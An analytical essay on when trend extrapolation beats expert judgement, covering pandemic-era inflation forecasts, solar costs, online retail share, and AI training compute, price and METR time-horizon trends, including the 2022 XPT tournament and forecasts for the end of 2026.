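The members of the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee publish inflation projections every quarter. The Chicago Fed's *Forecasting Inflation During the Pandemic* (2025) compares these with the outcomes, using a price index that leaves out food and energy. The table adds two simple forecasts calculated from the same figures, the last of which repeats the previous year's change.

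| Forecast | For 2021, made in December 2020 | For 2022, made in December 2021 | For 2023, made in December 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fed officials (median) | 1.8% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| No change | below 2% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Last year's change repeated | below 2% | above 7% | above 9.5% |
| Outcome | 4.5% | 4.7% | 3.1% |

Nothing in the past figures pointed to the jump in 2021, and all three forecasts missed it by more than 2.5 points. A year later, the past figures included the new level, and the no-change forecast for 2022 was almost exactly right, while the officials' forecast was 2 points too low. For 2023 the officials were closer. Their forecast was 0.8 points too low, and the no-change forecast was 1.4 points too high. Extending the rise would have given forecasts that were far too high for both years.

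In December 2021, the officials expected inflation to go back towards 2%, the Fed's official target, as they had for a decade. They can't have been anchored to the latest figure, since they forecast a fall of almost 2 points from it. According to the San Francisco Fed's *Examining the Performance of FOMC Inflation Forecasts* (2024), their projections were almost all too high from 2012 to 2020 and almost all too low from 2021 to 2023. Expecting a return towards 2% explains both errors, and it was reasonable up to a point because the officials set interest rates with that target in mind.

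Private forecasters made the same mistake. The Survey of Professional Forecasters sends its panelists the recent data, yet in May 2021 the median of their 36 inflation forecasts for that year was still only 2.3%. Furman (2022) cites this figure in asking why nearly everyone got 2021 wrong. The survey's quarterly reports, beginning with the Philadelphia Fed's *First Quarter 2021 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2021), allow a closer test because each gives the panel's estimate of consumer price inflation in the current quarter and its forecast for that quarter from three months earlier.

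| Survey | Panel's forecast for the next quarter | No change | Last change repeated | Panel's estimate for that quarter, one survey later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter 2021 | 2.1% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| Second quarter 2021 | 2.6% | 3.2% | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| Third quarter 2021 | 2.6% | 5.2% | 7.2% | 4.6% |
| Fourth quarter 2021 | 3.0% | 4.6% | 4.0% | 5.5% |

Compared with the last column, the panel's forecasts were off by an average of 2.05 points, the no-change forecast by 1.05, and the repeated-change forecast by 1.4. The sizes of these errors are approximate because the last column contains the panel's own estimates, made partway through each quarter, rather than official figures.

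The panel's longer forecasts hardly moved. In the Philadelphia Fed's *Fourth Quarter 2020 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2020), panelists expected inflation to average 2.12% over ten years. In its *Fourth Quarter 2021 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2021), they expected 2.55%. That may well have been wise, because a temporary surge should barely change a ten-year average. Their serious misjudgement was about the next few quarters. In the summer of 2021, they put current inflation at 5.2% and thought it would halve by autumn (Philadelphia Fed, 2021).

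Slow revision also occurred outside the United States. In *How we missed the inflation surge*, Koch and Noureldin (2024) found that the International Monetary Fund's forecasts for a large group of countries from early 2021 to late 2022 were biased, and that the Fund revised them too little as new data arrived.

American households raised their inflation expectations much faster. Their median expectation for the coming year was 3.4% in April 2021, according to the New York Fed's *Inflation Expectations Increase in the Short-Term, Remain Stable in the Medium-Term* (2021). The New York Fed's *Further Rise in Consumers' Short- and Medium-Term Inflation Expectations* (2021) reports that it reached 5.2% in August, the tenth monthly rise in a row. By June 2022 it was 6.8%, according to Banking Exchange's *NY Fed* (2022), and consumer prices had risen 9.1% in a year.

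The Chicago Fed compared two household surveys with a panel of investment-bank economists. The table gives their average errors, in percentage points, when forecasting consumer price inflation a year ahead.

| Forecasters | June 2013 to February 2019 | April 2020 to December 2023 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank economists | 0.70 | 2.57 | 1.44 |
| Households, University of Michigan survey | 1.22 | 2.18 | 1.60 |
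| Households, New York Fed survey | 1.83 | 2.55 | 2.11 |

Households had always overestimated inflation, so the surge could have made their forecasts look accurate by luck. The Chicago Fed checked this by subtracting each group's average pre-pandemic error from its forecasts. After this adjustment, the economists' error in the later period was 3.01 points, and the households' errors were 2.48 and 2.49.

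Households may have done well just by expecting inflation to stay where it was. In the New York Fed survey, the median expectation tracked current inflation so closely that it was almost a no-change forecast. That habit stops working when inflation falls, and the economists were again more accurate from about mid-2023. The Chicago Fed doubts that this fully explains the households' success, partly because they raised their forecasts in early 2020, before inflation had risen. They may also have been worried about the pandemic in general and turned out to be right for the wrong reason. In early 2025 household expectations jumped again while inflation barely moved, so people who react quickly may also give false alarms.

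### Solar costs

Solar power kept growing when experts expected the trend to weaken. For more than a decade, the main long-term projections that the International Energy Agency publishes each year showed annual additions of solar capacity levelling off near the current rate, but the additions kept growing. In effect, the agency repeated a no-change forecast of annual additions from a higher starting point. The agency does not call these projections forecasts. They assume that governments stick to policies already adopted or announced, and many governments went further.

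Underestimating construction also leads to overestimating cost. Engineers often describe falling costs with Wright's law, under which every doubling of the total amount ever built cuts the cost by a fixed percentage. In symbols,

C = C₀ × (Q / Q₀)^(−b)

where C₀ is the cost when the total built is Q₀, and C is the cost once the total reaches Q. If each doubling cuts costs by 20%, b is about 0.32.

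Suppose the world has built 100 units of some technology and adds 20 this year. If it adds 20 every year, the total reaches 300 after ten years and the cost falls by 30%. If yearly additions grow by 30% a year instead, the total reaches about 950 and the cost falls by 52%. A forecaster who assumed flat additions when they were actually growing would expect far too small a fall, even if they knew exactly how cost responds to production.

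The alternative, usually called Moore's law, ignores production and assumes that cost falls by the same percentage every year. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested both rules against expert judgement on six energy technologies for which researchers had earlier collected experts' cost forecasts. They produced the forecasts each rule would have given from various past years, then compared these and the experts' forecasts with actual costs in 2019.

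The fitted rules' middle forecasts were closer to the 2019 costs than the experts' were, and their ranges contained those costs more often. For 2030, the experts also generally gave narrower ranges than the rules did. But both experts and rules underestimated progress in almost every technology, so a straight extrapolation was still too cautious. A no-change forecast would have been worse than either wherever costs fell faster than both predicted.

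Experts may hesitate to forecast publicly that a steep trend will continue. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that anyone forecasting an 80% fall in cost over ten years risks being "laughed out of the room", even though solar costs had already fallen that fast. An 80% fall over ten years is about 15% a year. An expert who expected half that pace on a logarithmic chart would forecast a 55% fall, so a technology that costs 100 today would cost 45 instead of 20. This resembles the trend damping seen in laboratory experiments, but the participants there had no professional reputation to protect. Experts may also expect costs to reach a floor. Solar prices did rise a little in early 2021, when polysilicon, the main raw material, became much more expensive.

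It is hard to say whether a chart would have helped these experts. Specialists already know roughly how quickly their technology has become cheaper. If they discounted a trend they knew about, showing it to them again might not change their forecasts much, and an extrapolation shown with its past accuracy might change them more. There is some evidence that such extrapolations are reliable beyond solar. Way et al. (2022) estimated the cost of replacing fossil fuels using methods that had made reliable predictions in tests on more than 50 technologies.

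The main reason for caution about the six-technology comparison is that it covers a single period and technologies whose costs tend to move together, so it contains fewer than six independent tests. Laura Diaz Anadon, one of the scientists behind the comparison, makes this point in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*.

### The jump in online shopping

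Before 2020, the online share of American retail sales rose so steadily that it was easy to forecast. It reached 11.2% at the end of 2019, according to FRED's *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales*. In the second quarter of 2020, with many shops closed, it jumped to 16.3%.

A straight line fitted to 2017–2019 rises by 0.92 points a year and gives 11.4% for that quarter. The actual share was 4.9 points higher, a gap equal to a little over five years' growth at that rate. Shopify, a Canadian company that provides software for online shops, expected a gap of this size to last. In a July 2022 memo quoted by Fortune (2022), its chief executive, Tobi Lütke, wrote that the company had bet that online shopping would "permanently leap ahead by 5 or even 10 years". *Shopify lays off 10 per cent of staff* (Hemmadi, 2022) reports that the company worked to double its engineering staff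 in 2021. At the time of the memo, Lütke was cutting about a tenth of the workforce, some 1,000 people.

Lütke's five-year figure was a fair reading of the chart in mid-2020. The table shows how four forecasts made then would have scored. The second and third start from the 16.3% peak.

| Forecast | Second quarter of 2022 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Old trend line | 13.2% | 16.7% |
| No change from the peak | 16.3% | 16.3% |
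| Permanent leap, then the old growth rate | 18.1% | 21.6% |
| No change from the end of 2019 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| Outcome | 14.2% | 16.9% |

By the time of the memo, online shopping was about one year ahead of the old trend line, not five. The old trend line was the best of the four forecasts at both dates. The no-change forecast from the peak was poor for 2022 and looks excellent for 2026, but only because growth happened to bring the share back to about that level.

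The share never fell back to its earlier level. After dropping to 14.9% in the third quarter of 2020, it stayed between 14.2% and 15% for more than two years while the old trend line rose to meet it. Its lead over that line was 3.3 points in the third quarter of 2020, 2.3 points in the second quarter of 2021 and 1.0 point a year later. If the jump had been permanent, the lead would have stayed at 4.9 points. A forecaster who checked the lead every quarter could have seen it shrinking a full year before the memo, though the share alone would have looked like a new plateau.

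The cause of the jump in online spending was also a reason to expect that it might not last. *Back to Trend* (Alcedo, Cavallo and colleagues, 2022) used Mastercard data from 47 economies. It found that the online share of card spending had risen most where people were confined to their homes, and that government payments added to the effect when restrictions were tight. Both the confinement and the payments were temporary. On average, the online share peaked 57% above its 2019 level. In April 2023 it was 16% above, within one point of what the 2018–2019 trend predicted. When economies are weighted by spending, slightly more of the jump remains. The average gap from the trend was 3.1 percentage points at the peak and 0.6 in April 2023, so about a fifth had lasted.

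Mid-2020 was still a hard moment to judge, because one high value fits a temporary shock as well as a change of level, and in series that rarely break, system neglect inclines people to see a change of level. The memo describes a more deliberate choice, since Lütke wrote that the company couldn't know, but had to expand if there was a chance of a permanent leap. A company that expects to lose more by being too small than too large can reasonably plan for an outcome it thinks is unlikely, so the layoffs alone don't prove that Shopify's forecast was foolish. Amazon had also built for more growth than came, and Retail TouchPoints' *Shopify Cuts Workforce 10% as Ecommerce Demand Cools* reports that Amazon delayed or cancelled 16 warehouse openings that month.

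Whether the share returned to trend depends on which years set the trend. Between 1998 and 2019, it rose by only 0.49 points a year on average, according to ITIF (2022), an American policy institute. Extending that slower rate from the end of 2019 gives 12.4% for the second quarter of 2022 and 14.3% for early 2026. The actual share was 1.8 points higher in 2022 and 2.6 points higher in 2026. An organiser who had shown forecasters the full record with its average growth rate would now conclude that the pandemic changed online shopping for good, but one who had shown the last three years would not.

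The outcome itself can be revised. The figure for early 2026 was 16.9% in the Census Bureau's May data, but FRED listed it as 17.7% in November. That 0.8-point revision is larger than the 0.2-point gap from the trend line, so a question about such a series should name the release that will settle it.

### Famous breaks are a biased sample

People remember forecasts that failed, which skews any collection of cases like these. A trend chart that makes forecasts worse at breaks can still help on average, but a writer who collects only breaks will find harm in every case. Collecting only technologies that kept getting cheaper, such as solar, creates the opposite bias and makes extrapolation seem to always work.

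Which inflation forecasters were most accurate depends on the period. From 2020 to 2023, household surveys were at least as accurate as bank economists, but over the whole decade, including the calm years, the economists had the lowest average error of the three groups. Anyone choosing a panel in 2019 needed the whole-decade comparison, because nobody knew that a surge was coming. The Chicago Fed makes a related point about hindsight, that a well-founded forecast can turn out wrong because of an event such as the invasion of Ukraine.

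The cases are also less independent than they look. The same pandemic disrupted social attitudes, inflation and online shopping, so they are closer to one large surprise than to three separate ones. The pandemic was unusual in having an obvious start date and restrictions that people expected to end. Breaks without a clear start, such as a gradual slowdown, rarely become well known.

Choosing the series before anyone knows the outcome removes much of this bias. The Forecasting Collaborative came closest to doing so. It chose its twelve measures in spring 2020, recorded every forecast publicly and reported all the results. But it picked the measures partly because earlier research linked them to epidemics, so they were more likely than most series to break. An organiser who wants a fair average has to include ordinary series too, and keep scoring them even if they don't break.

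Even with a better sample, we wouldn't know how showing the history affected the forecasts, because no one in these cases gave a random group of forecasters the question without it. The social scientists all saw the plot, the professional forecasters all had the latest inflation figure, and the energy specialists and Shopify's managers knew their own industries. In house-price experiments, which did have such a control group, people gave last year's growth too little weight in their one-year forecasts.

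The Bank of Italy's trial provides partial evidence on inflation. Seeing the latest figure hardly changed firms' forecasts during the surge, so it can't have caused much of their error.

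## Extrapolating AI compute and cost trends

Energy experts underestimated solar power because they doubted a steep trend, and Shopify hired too many people because it bet on a sudden jump. Forecasters of AI's inputs have made both mistakes within a few years of each other. The input they watch most closely is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It has grown exponentially for decades, but its growth rate has changed so much that a line fitted to one period often fails to predict the next.

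### Breaks in the growth of training compute

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla et al., 2022) estimates that the training compute of notable AI systems doubled roughly every 20 months until about 2010, about as fast as chips improved. Compute then doubled about every six months as researchers turned to large neural networks. A forecaster who extended the old trend for six years after the break would have predicted 12-fold growth, but the new rate gave about 4,000-fold.

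In 2018, before that estimate appeared, OpenAI published a much shorter doubling time of 3.4 months, based on the largest training runs since 2012. Over six years, that rate gives 21.2 doublings and multiplies compute about 2.4 million times, while a six-month doubling time gives 12 doublings and multiplies it 4,096 times. Two forecasters who started from the same run and disagreed only about the doubling time would end up a factor of about 580 apart.

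The largest run on OpenAI's chart used roughly 10²³ operations. Seven years later, the largest run known to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such figures, was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶. Compute for the largest runs therefore grew a few thousandfold, slightly slower than doubling every six months. The 2018 line was far too steep, so those who doubted it were right.

The trend covered only about five years and a handful of record runs, so one or two unusually large runs at the end could skew its slope. Cost, which a chart of compute doesn't show, was another reason to doubt that the trend would continue. Chips don't become 11 times cheaper every year, so growth at that pace had to come mostly from bigger budgets, which are limited.

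More recent estimates are closer together. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) fits a line to twelve leading models from 2012 to 2026, while Epoch AI (2026) covers only frontier language models since 2020. The table shows each rate extrapolated over six years.

| Estimate | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over six years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues | Before 2010 | 1.5× | 20 months | 12× |
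| OpenAI | From 2012 to 2018 | 11.5× | 3.4 months | 2.4 million× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 2010 to 2022 | 4.2× | 5.8 months | 5,500× |
| *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* | 2012 to 2026 | 3.5× | 6.6 months | 1,800× |
| Epoch AI | 2020 to 2026 | 5× | 5.2 months | 15,600× |

The last three rates look similar, but over six years the highest gives more than eight times as much growth as the lowest. Epoch AI's 90% interval of 4× to 6× a year compounds to between 4,096-fold and about 47,000-fold growth over the same period. An organiser who prints "5× a year" without the interval gives forecasters a false sense of precision.

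The estimated growth rate also depends on the method used. The first and last values in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, about 10¹⁷ and 3 × 10²⁶ operations, imply growth of 4.8× a year. A line fitted to all twelve models gives 3.5×, because the ten in between don't lie on a straight line from the first to the last. Extended to 2035, the two rates give projections that differ by a factor of about 16.

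Training compute may not keep growing at its current rate, partly because training runs may stop getting longer. Epoch AI estimates that runs have lengthened by 1.4× a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. On current trends, developers would reach that limit around 2027. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calculates that growth of 5× a year until 2030 would allow about 3,000 times more compute than today. If runs stop lengthening in 2027 and nothing else changes, growth would drop to about 3.6× a year, and the increase by 2030 would be about 1,100 times.

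Chip supply is another constraint. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about 6× a year in 2023 but has grown about 2.5× a year since, according to Epoch AI's 2026 figures. The largest training runs can grow faster than this supply only by using a larger share of it.

Growth in training compute may already have paused. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that developers stopped scaling up pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, after OpenAI's GPT-4.5. It attributes this to a shortage of data centres and the discovery of more efficient ways to turn compute into performance, and says Epoch AI's researchers expected the old trend to resume with GPT-6. In mid-2026, the largest run Epoch AI knew of was still Grok 4, released a year earlier. On the 5× trend, someone should by then have trained a model with about 2.5 × 10²⁷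 operations, so either growth had slowed or a developer had trained such a model without disclosing it.

### When the displayed series is wrong

Most leading developers no longer publish how much compute they use, so many recent points on a compute chart are outsiders' estimates. In a rare check on these figures, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have typically been too high. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations.

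The next day, on LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov revised one such estimate in reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic first trained its Claude Opus 4 series with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, on about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The new guess was about 25,000 chips using 16-bit arithmetic instead of 8-bit, which runs about half as fast on these chips, so half the chips would do a quarter of the operations. A chart that counts both kinds of operation the same way can therefore show a fourfold difference where the hardware differed only twofold.

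The effect of such errors on a trend depends on where they fall. If every estimate is four times too high, the line sits too high but has the right slope. If the early figures came from developers and only the latest are inflated guesses, the slope is too steep as well. For example, if compute grew 4× a year for six years but the last estimate is four times too high, a line from the first point to the last shows growth of about 5× a year. These errors collect at the recent end of the chart, where forecasters look for a break, so they can create a false acceleration or hide a real slowdown.

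Kaplan's disclosure doesn't overturn Epoch AI's 5× estimate. It covers most of Anthropic's models but no other company's, and Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more. If the errors are in smaller models, a series of the largest runs changes little. An organiser can still label which points developers disclosed and which outsiders estimated, and show the estimates as ranges.

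Even an accurate compute chart may now be a weaker guide to what a model can do. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's explanation for the low figures: algorithms have improved so quickly that compute alone has become a poor indicator of capability. Forecasting capability from the compute trend assumes a stable relation between the two, and that relation can also break.

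### The price of a given capability

Prices are easier to observe than training compute because companies publish them. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the price of reaching a fixed score on a test has fallen about 13-fold a year, or 47% a quarter. Their estimate for Epoch AI is based on the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games over the past three years. Coarser evidence suggests a similar rate back to November 2021.

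The rate of price decline varies widely by task. Prices fell by a factor of 7 to 10 a year for games and 16 to 19 for mathematics. Over two years, the slowest of these rates gives about a 50-fold drop and the fastest about a 360-fold drop, so a forecaster who sees only the average could be several times off in either direction.

How fast prices fall depends even more on the age of the capability. When a model first reaches a score, the price of achieving that score falls 66% a quarter, or about 75-fold a year. Two years later it falls 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new capability before competition brings the price down.

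Because of that slowdown, extending a line from a few early prices overestimates the later fall. If the quarterly rate slows evenly from the first figure to the second over two years, the price falls about 350-fold in total. Extending the initial pace for two years gives a 5,600-fold fall, while using the 13-fold annual average gives about 170-fold. For a score that models first reached two years ago, the average overestimates the fall, giving 13-fold over the next year when the recent pace gives at most 4.7-fold. An organiser who displays a price series should therefore state when a model first reached that score.

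Earlier estimates varied widely. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. An older Epoch AI analysis found factors of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the performance level, and warned that the fastest declines were recent and might not persist. It estimated that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year.

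Roodman and Bye give an example to try these rates on. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

| Yearly fall in price | Price after 18 months |
|---|---|
| 5× | 2.7 cents |
| 10× | 0.9 cents |
| 13× | 0.6 cents |
| 40× | 0.12 cents |
| 900× | 0.001 cents |
| Actual price | 0.04 cents |

The 40-fold rate, which came from the same kind of question, gave the closest forecast, but it was still three times too high. A forecaster who distrusted that rate and assumed a more moderate 10-fold fall would have made a forecast more than 20 times too high. But this is a single example, probably a striking one, and it starts when the score was new, so prices were bound to fall faster than average. None of the panels described so far forecast this quantity, so we can't tell whether people would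 have been more accurate than the trend line.

The price series may also mislead forecasters. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's post, pointed out that AI companies make large losses, so investors may be subsidizing part of the fall in prices. If so, prices could stop falling, or rise, when the subsidies end, without any change in the technology.

### Training costs in the 2022 tournament

The largest models became more expensive to train even as a given capability became cheaper to use. Forecasters predicted future training costs in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes the tournament's design. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages, refining their own forecasts and then discussing them in teams. Teams wrote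 down their reasons and could win prizes for good ones. On questions about the distant future, which could not be scored against outcomes in time, the organisers scored people on how well they predicted other forecasters' answers. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

For one question, forecasters estimated how much developers would spend on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Hadshar reports in a second post that the median estimate for 2024 was $35 million among superforecasters and $60 million among experts. Only about two-thirds of those experts worked on AI or on catastrophic risks in general.

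The teams' written explanations cited past data, including a cost of $4.6 million for OpenAI's GPT-3, estimates for DeepMind's AlphaZero and Google's PaLM, and a note by the research group AI Impacts on how long costs could keep growing. The explanations don't show which of these figures came with the question and which the teams found themselves. No group forecast without the figures, so nobody can calculate how much weight the teams gave the trend.

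Several teams thought the trend had already broken. One wrote that training cost seemed "stuck in the $10M figure for the last few years", and noted that AlphaZero, from 2017, and PaLM, from 2022, had cost about the same. Another wrote that costs "seem to have flattened out". It estimated that the earlier trend implied a run costing between $200 million and $1.5 billion in 2021, and nothing close had appeared. It also cited the AI Impacts note for the point that the trend would reach $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the largest companies' entire budgets.

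These were good reasons to reject the old trend line, which came from the same period as OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time. But it was a mistake to treat the flat stretch after it as the new trend. Epoch AI put the cost of the largest run in 2023 at $60 million, which already exceeded the superforecasters' figure for the end of 2024. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, though that figure may cover more than the final run.

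The plateau was partly an illusion caused by secrecy. OpenAI later disclosed that GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022, more than two months before the tournament closed, so the trend had already broken but the charts didn't yet show it.

The forecasters still did better than either simple rule. Repeating the $10 million would have been at least six times too low, and extending the old trend would have been about two thousand times too high or more. They had allowed for a 3.5-fold rise in two years. Their main short-run problem was the $10 million baseline, because even fairly rapid growth from it fell short of what happened.

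### Growth rates from the past and growth rates from judgement

The main disagreement about the longer run was over growth. Hadshar compares the tournament's forecasts with the inputs to Epoch AI's Direct Approach, a 2023 model that estimates when AI will match people on an economically transformative task. The model's default inputs extrapolate past trends, and Epoch AI said they didn't represent its staff's overall views.

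| | Superforecasters | Experts | Epoch AI's trend-based inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) | $60 million (2023) |
| Yearly growth in spending | 6.4% to 11% | 5.7% to 19.5% | 34% to 91.4% |
| Yearly growth in training efficiency | 23% to 58% | 41% to 70% | 62% to 350% |
| Model's median year for transformative AI | 2065 | 2052 | 2036 |

Replacing the trend-based inputs with the superforecasters' inputs changes the model's result by 29 years, and spending growth accounts for more of that difference than any other input.

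The comparison is imperfect. Epoch AI's ranges are 80% intervals, while the forecasters' ranges run from their median 5th percentile to their median 95th. Epoch AI also drew on research published after the tournament closed. The forecasters' spending growth is an average over the 26 years from 2024 to 2050, so someone who expected spending to triple every year for three years and then stay flat would have an average of only 13.5% a year, within the experts' range.

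If costs grew 91.4% a year for 26 years, a $60 million run would cost about $1,300 trillion in 2050, more than ten times the size of today's world economy. The forecasters were right that the trend couldn't last until 2050, but that gave them no reason to expect it to end by 2024.

Even Epoch AI's range was probably too low for the first few years. Roodman and Bye estimate that the price of a given AI capability falls six times as fast as the price of compute, which implies that compute gets about a third cheaper each year. If the largest runs use five times as much compute each year, their cost grows about 3.3-fold a year, from $60 million in 2023 to about $640 million in 2025. Growth of 91.4% a year from the same starting point gives $220 million, and the superforecasters' highest rate takes their $35 million to $39 million.

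That calculation relies on published compute figures, so it shares their faults. Company accounts provide separate evidence of the direction. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. This spending also covers experiments and serving customers, so it doesn't measure the cost of one training run. But it rules out the industry-wide restraint that some teams expected when they wrote that the days of "easy money" might be over.

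The training-efficiency question allows a cleaner comparison with a displayed trend, because the teams describe the data they had. It asked how much less compute than AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, a program would need to reach the same accuracy. A reference table showed a 44-fold improvement by May 2019, or 72% a year. Both groups' ranges for growth between 2024 and 2030 were entirely below that rate. Some teams expected such a fast rate to fall back towards normal, which is trend damping, and others noted that hardly anyone was still updating the table.

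Another error came from misdating the baseline value. One team extended the 44-fold figure over the four years from 2020 to 2024 and got 382-fold. But the figure was from May 2019, and the question ran to the end of 2024, more than five and a half years later. Extrapolating over that full period with another team's doubling time of 16 months gives about 800-fold. A forecaster who follows the trend can still make this error if the chart doesn't clearly show the date of its last point.

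Results for the tournament as a whole also favour the trend. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, individual forecasters beat neither a no-change forecast nor a simple extrapolation on the 38 questions with known outcomes. The group median did much better than individuals, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change forecast and none that it beat the extrapolation. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. It doesn't report a separate result for training costs.

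The forecasters underestimated AI progress but were too optimistic about the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. Superforecasters expected it to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50.

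## Extrapolating AI capability trends

The 2022 tournament's forecasters underestimated AI but were optimistic about green hydrogen, so general caution about technology can't explain their error. Nobody knows whether a chart of AI progress would have helped them. No published trial seems to have randomly assigned half of its forecasters to see such a chart. The Forecasting Research Institute reports no such split for the tournament or for its expert panel, and Epoch AI describes none in its review of a large 2025 survey. The evidence on AI capability is therefore observational.

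### One series with several growth rates

METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon by fitting a curve to its results on tasks of different lengths and finding the task length at which its chance of success falls to 50%. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

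In March 2025, METR found that the growth rate for 2023–2025 was within 11% of the rate for 2019–2025 when it left out its set of very short tasks. The gap was much larger in January 2026, after METR enlarged the test from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated 14 of the models. The doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days, which METR rounds to seven months, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, or about 4.3 months.

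Part of that change came from the larger version of the test, which made the trend steeper by lowering the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. A survey organiser who showed forecasters the chart in December and again in February would have given them different past estimates for the same models.

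The best model in November 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. The table extends that figure by 13 months, to the end of 2026, at each of METR's growth rates.

| Period used for the growth rate | Doubling time, old test | Forecast | Doubling time, new test | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 20 hours | 196 days | 20 hours |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 26 hours | 131 days | 41 hours |
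| Since 2024 | 109 days | 62 hours | 89 days | 110 hours |

Rounding the doubling time to seven months lowers the first forecast from 20 hours to 18, so the choice of window matters far more than the rounding. Even with the window fixed, METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, which gives forecasts from 27 to 65 hours.

Other measures also suggest that the trend changed in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's series accelerated by 40% in October. A line with a bend always fits past data at least as well as a straight one, as a commenter points out in *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, so a better fit alone proves little. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*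 uses the stricter test of predicting data left out of the fit. Three of its four measures sped up around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A single straight line best fit the fourth, a coding benchmark called WeirdML. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on.

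A forecaster who accepts that the pace changed still has to decide whether the change will last. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argues that it may not. Companies had been rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers, and it had nearly matched the scale of pretraining. If the boost stops there, it will have moved the old trend line forward by less than a year, which at a seven-month doubling time multiplies the time horizon by less than 3.3. Growth would then return to the old rate. On that view, the right forecast for the end of 2026 was 18 to 20 hours, because the five-hour starting point already included the boost.

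### Forecasts for the end of 2026

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher now at METR, had placed third among 421 people in a survey of forecasts for 2025. On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Looking back in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra wrote that the long-run trend had implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra raised that a little because the recent pace might be faster than the long-run trend.

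Cotra's forecast of 24 hours is, counted in doublings, about a third of the way from the 18 hours implied by a seven-month doubling time to the 40 hours implied by a 4.3-month one. But METR revised its test in the same month that Cotra made the forecast, and on the old test the rate since 2023 gave 26 hours. So Cotra may have given the recent trend more weight than this comparison suggests.

The January forecast held for about a month, until METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra then called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that by December the true time horizon would exceed 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

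The 12-hour estimate alone was weak evidence for such a large revision. Its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Starting from five hours, a seven-month doubling time would have given about 6.4 hours by then and a 4.3-month doubling time about 7.5, so the interval contained both. Cotra said not to take the 12-hour figure literally and relied on other evidence. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. AI agents had also completed some precisely specified projects, such as writing a web browser, that would take people weeks or months.

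Cotra gave another reason to expect the measure itself to speed up. A one-hour task is hard to split among several people, but a month-long project usually consists of smaller pieces. A model that can reliably do the pieces and keep good records might manage projects of almost any length, so its time horizon could rise very quickly after passing a few weeks. Forecasters can't tell from past data whether that will happen, because no model had reached that point.

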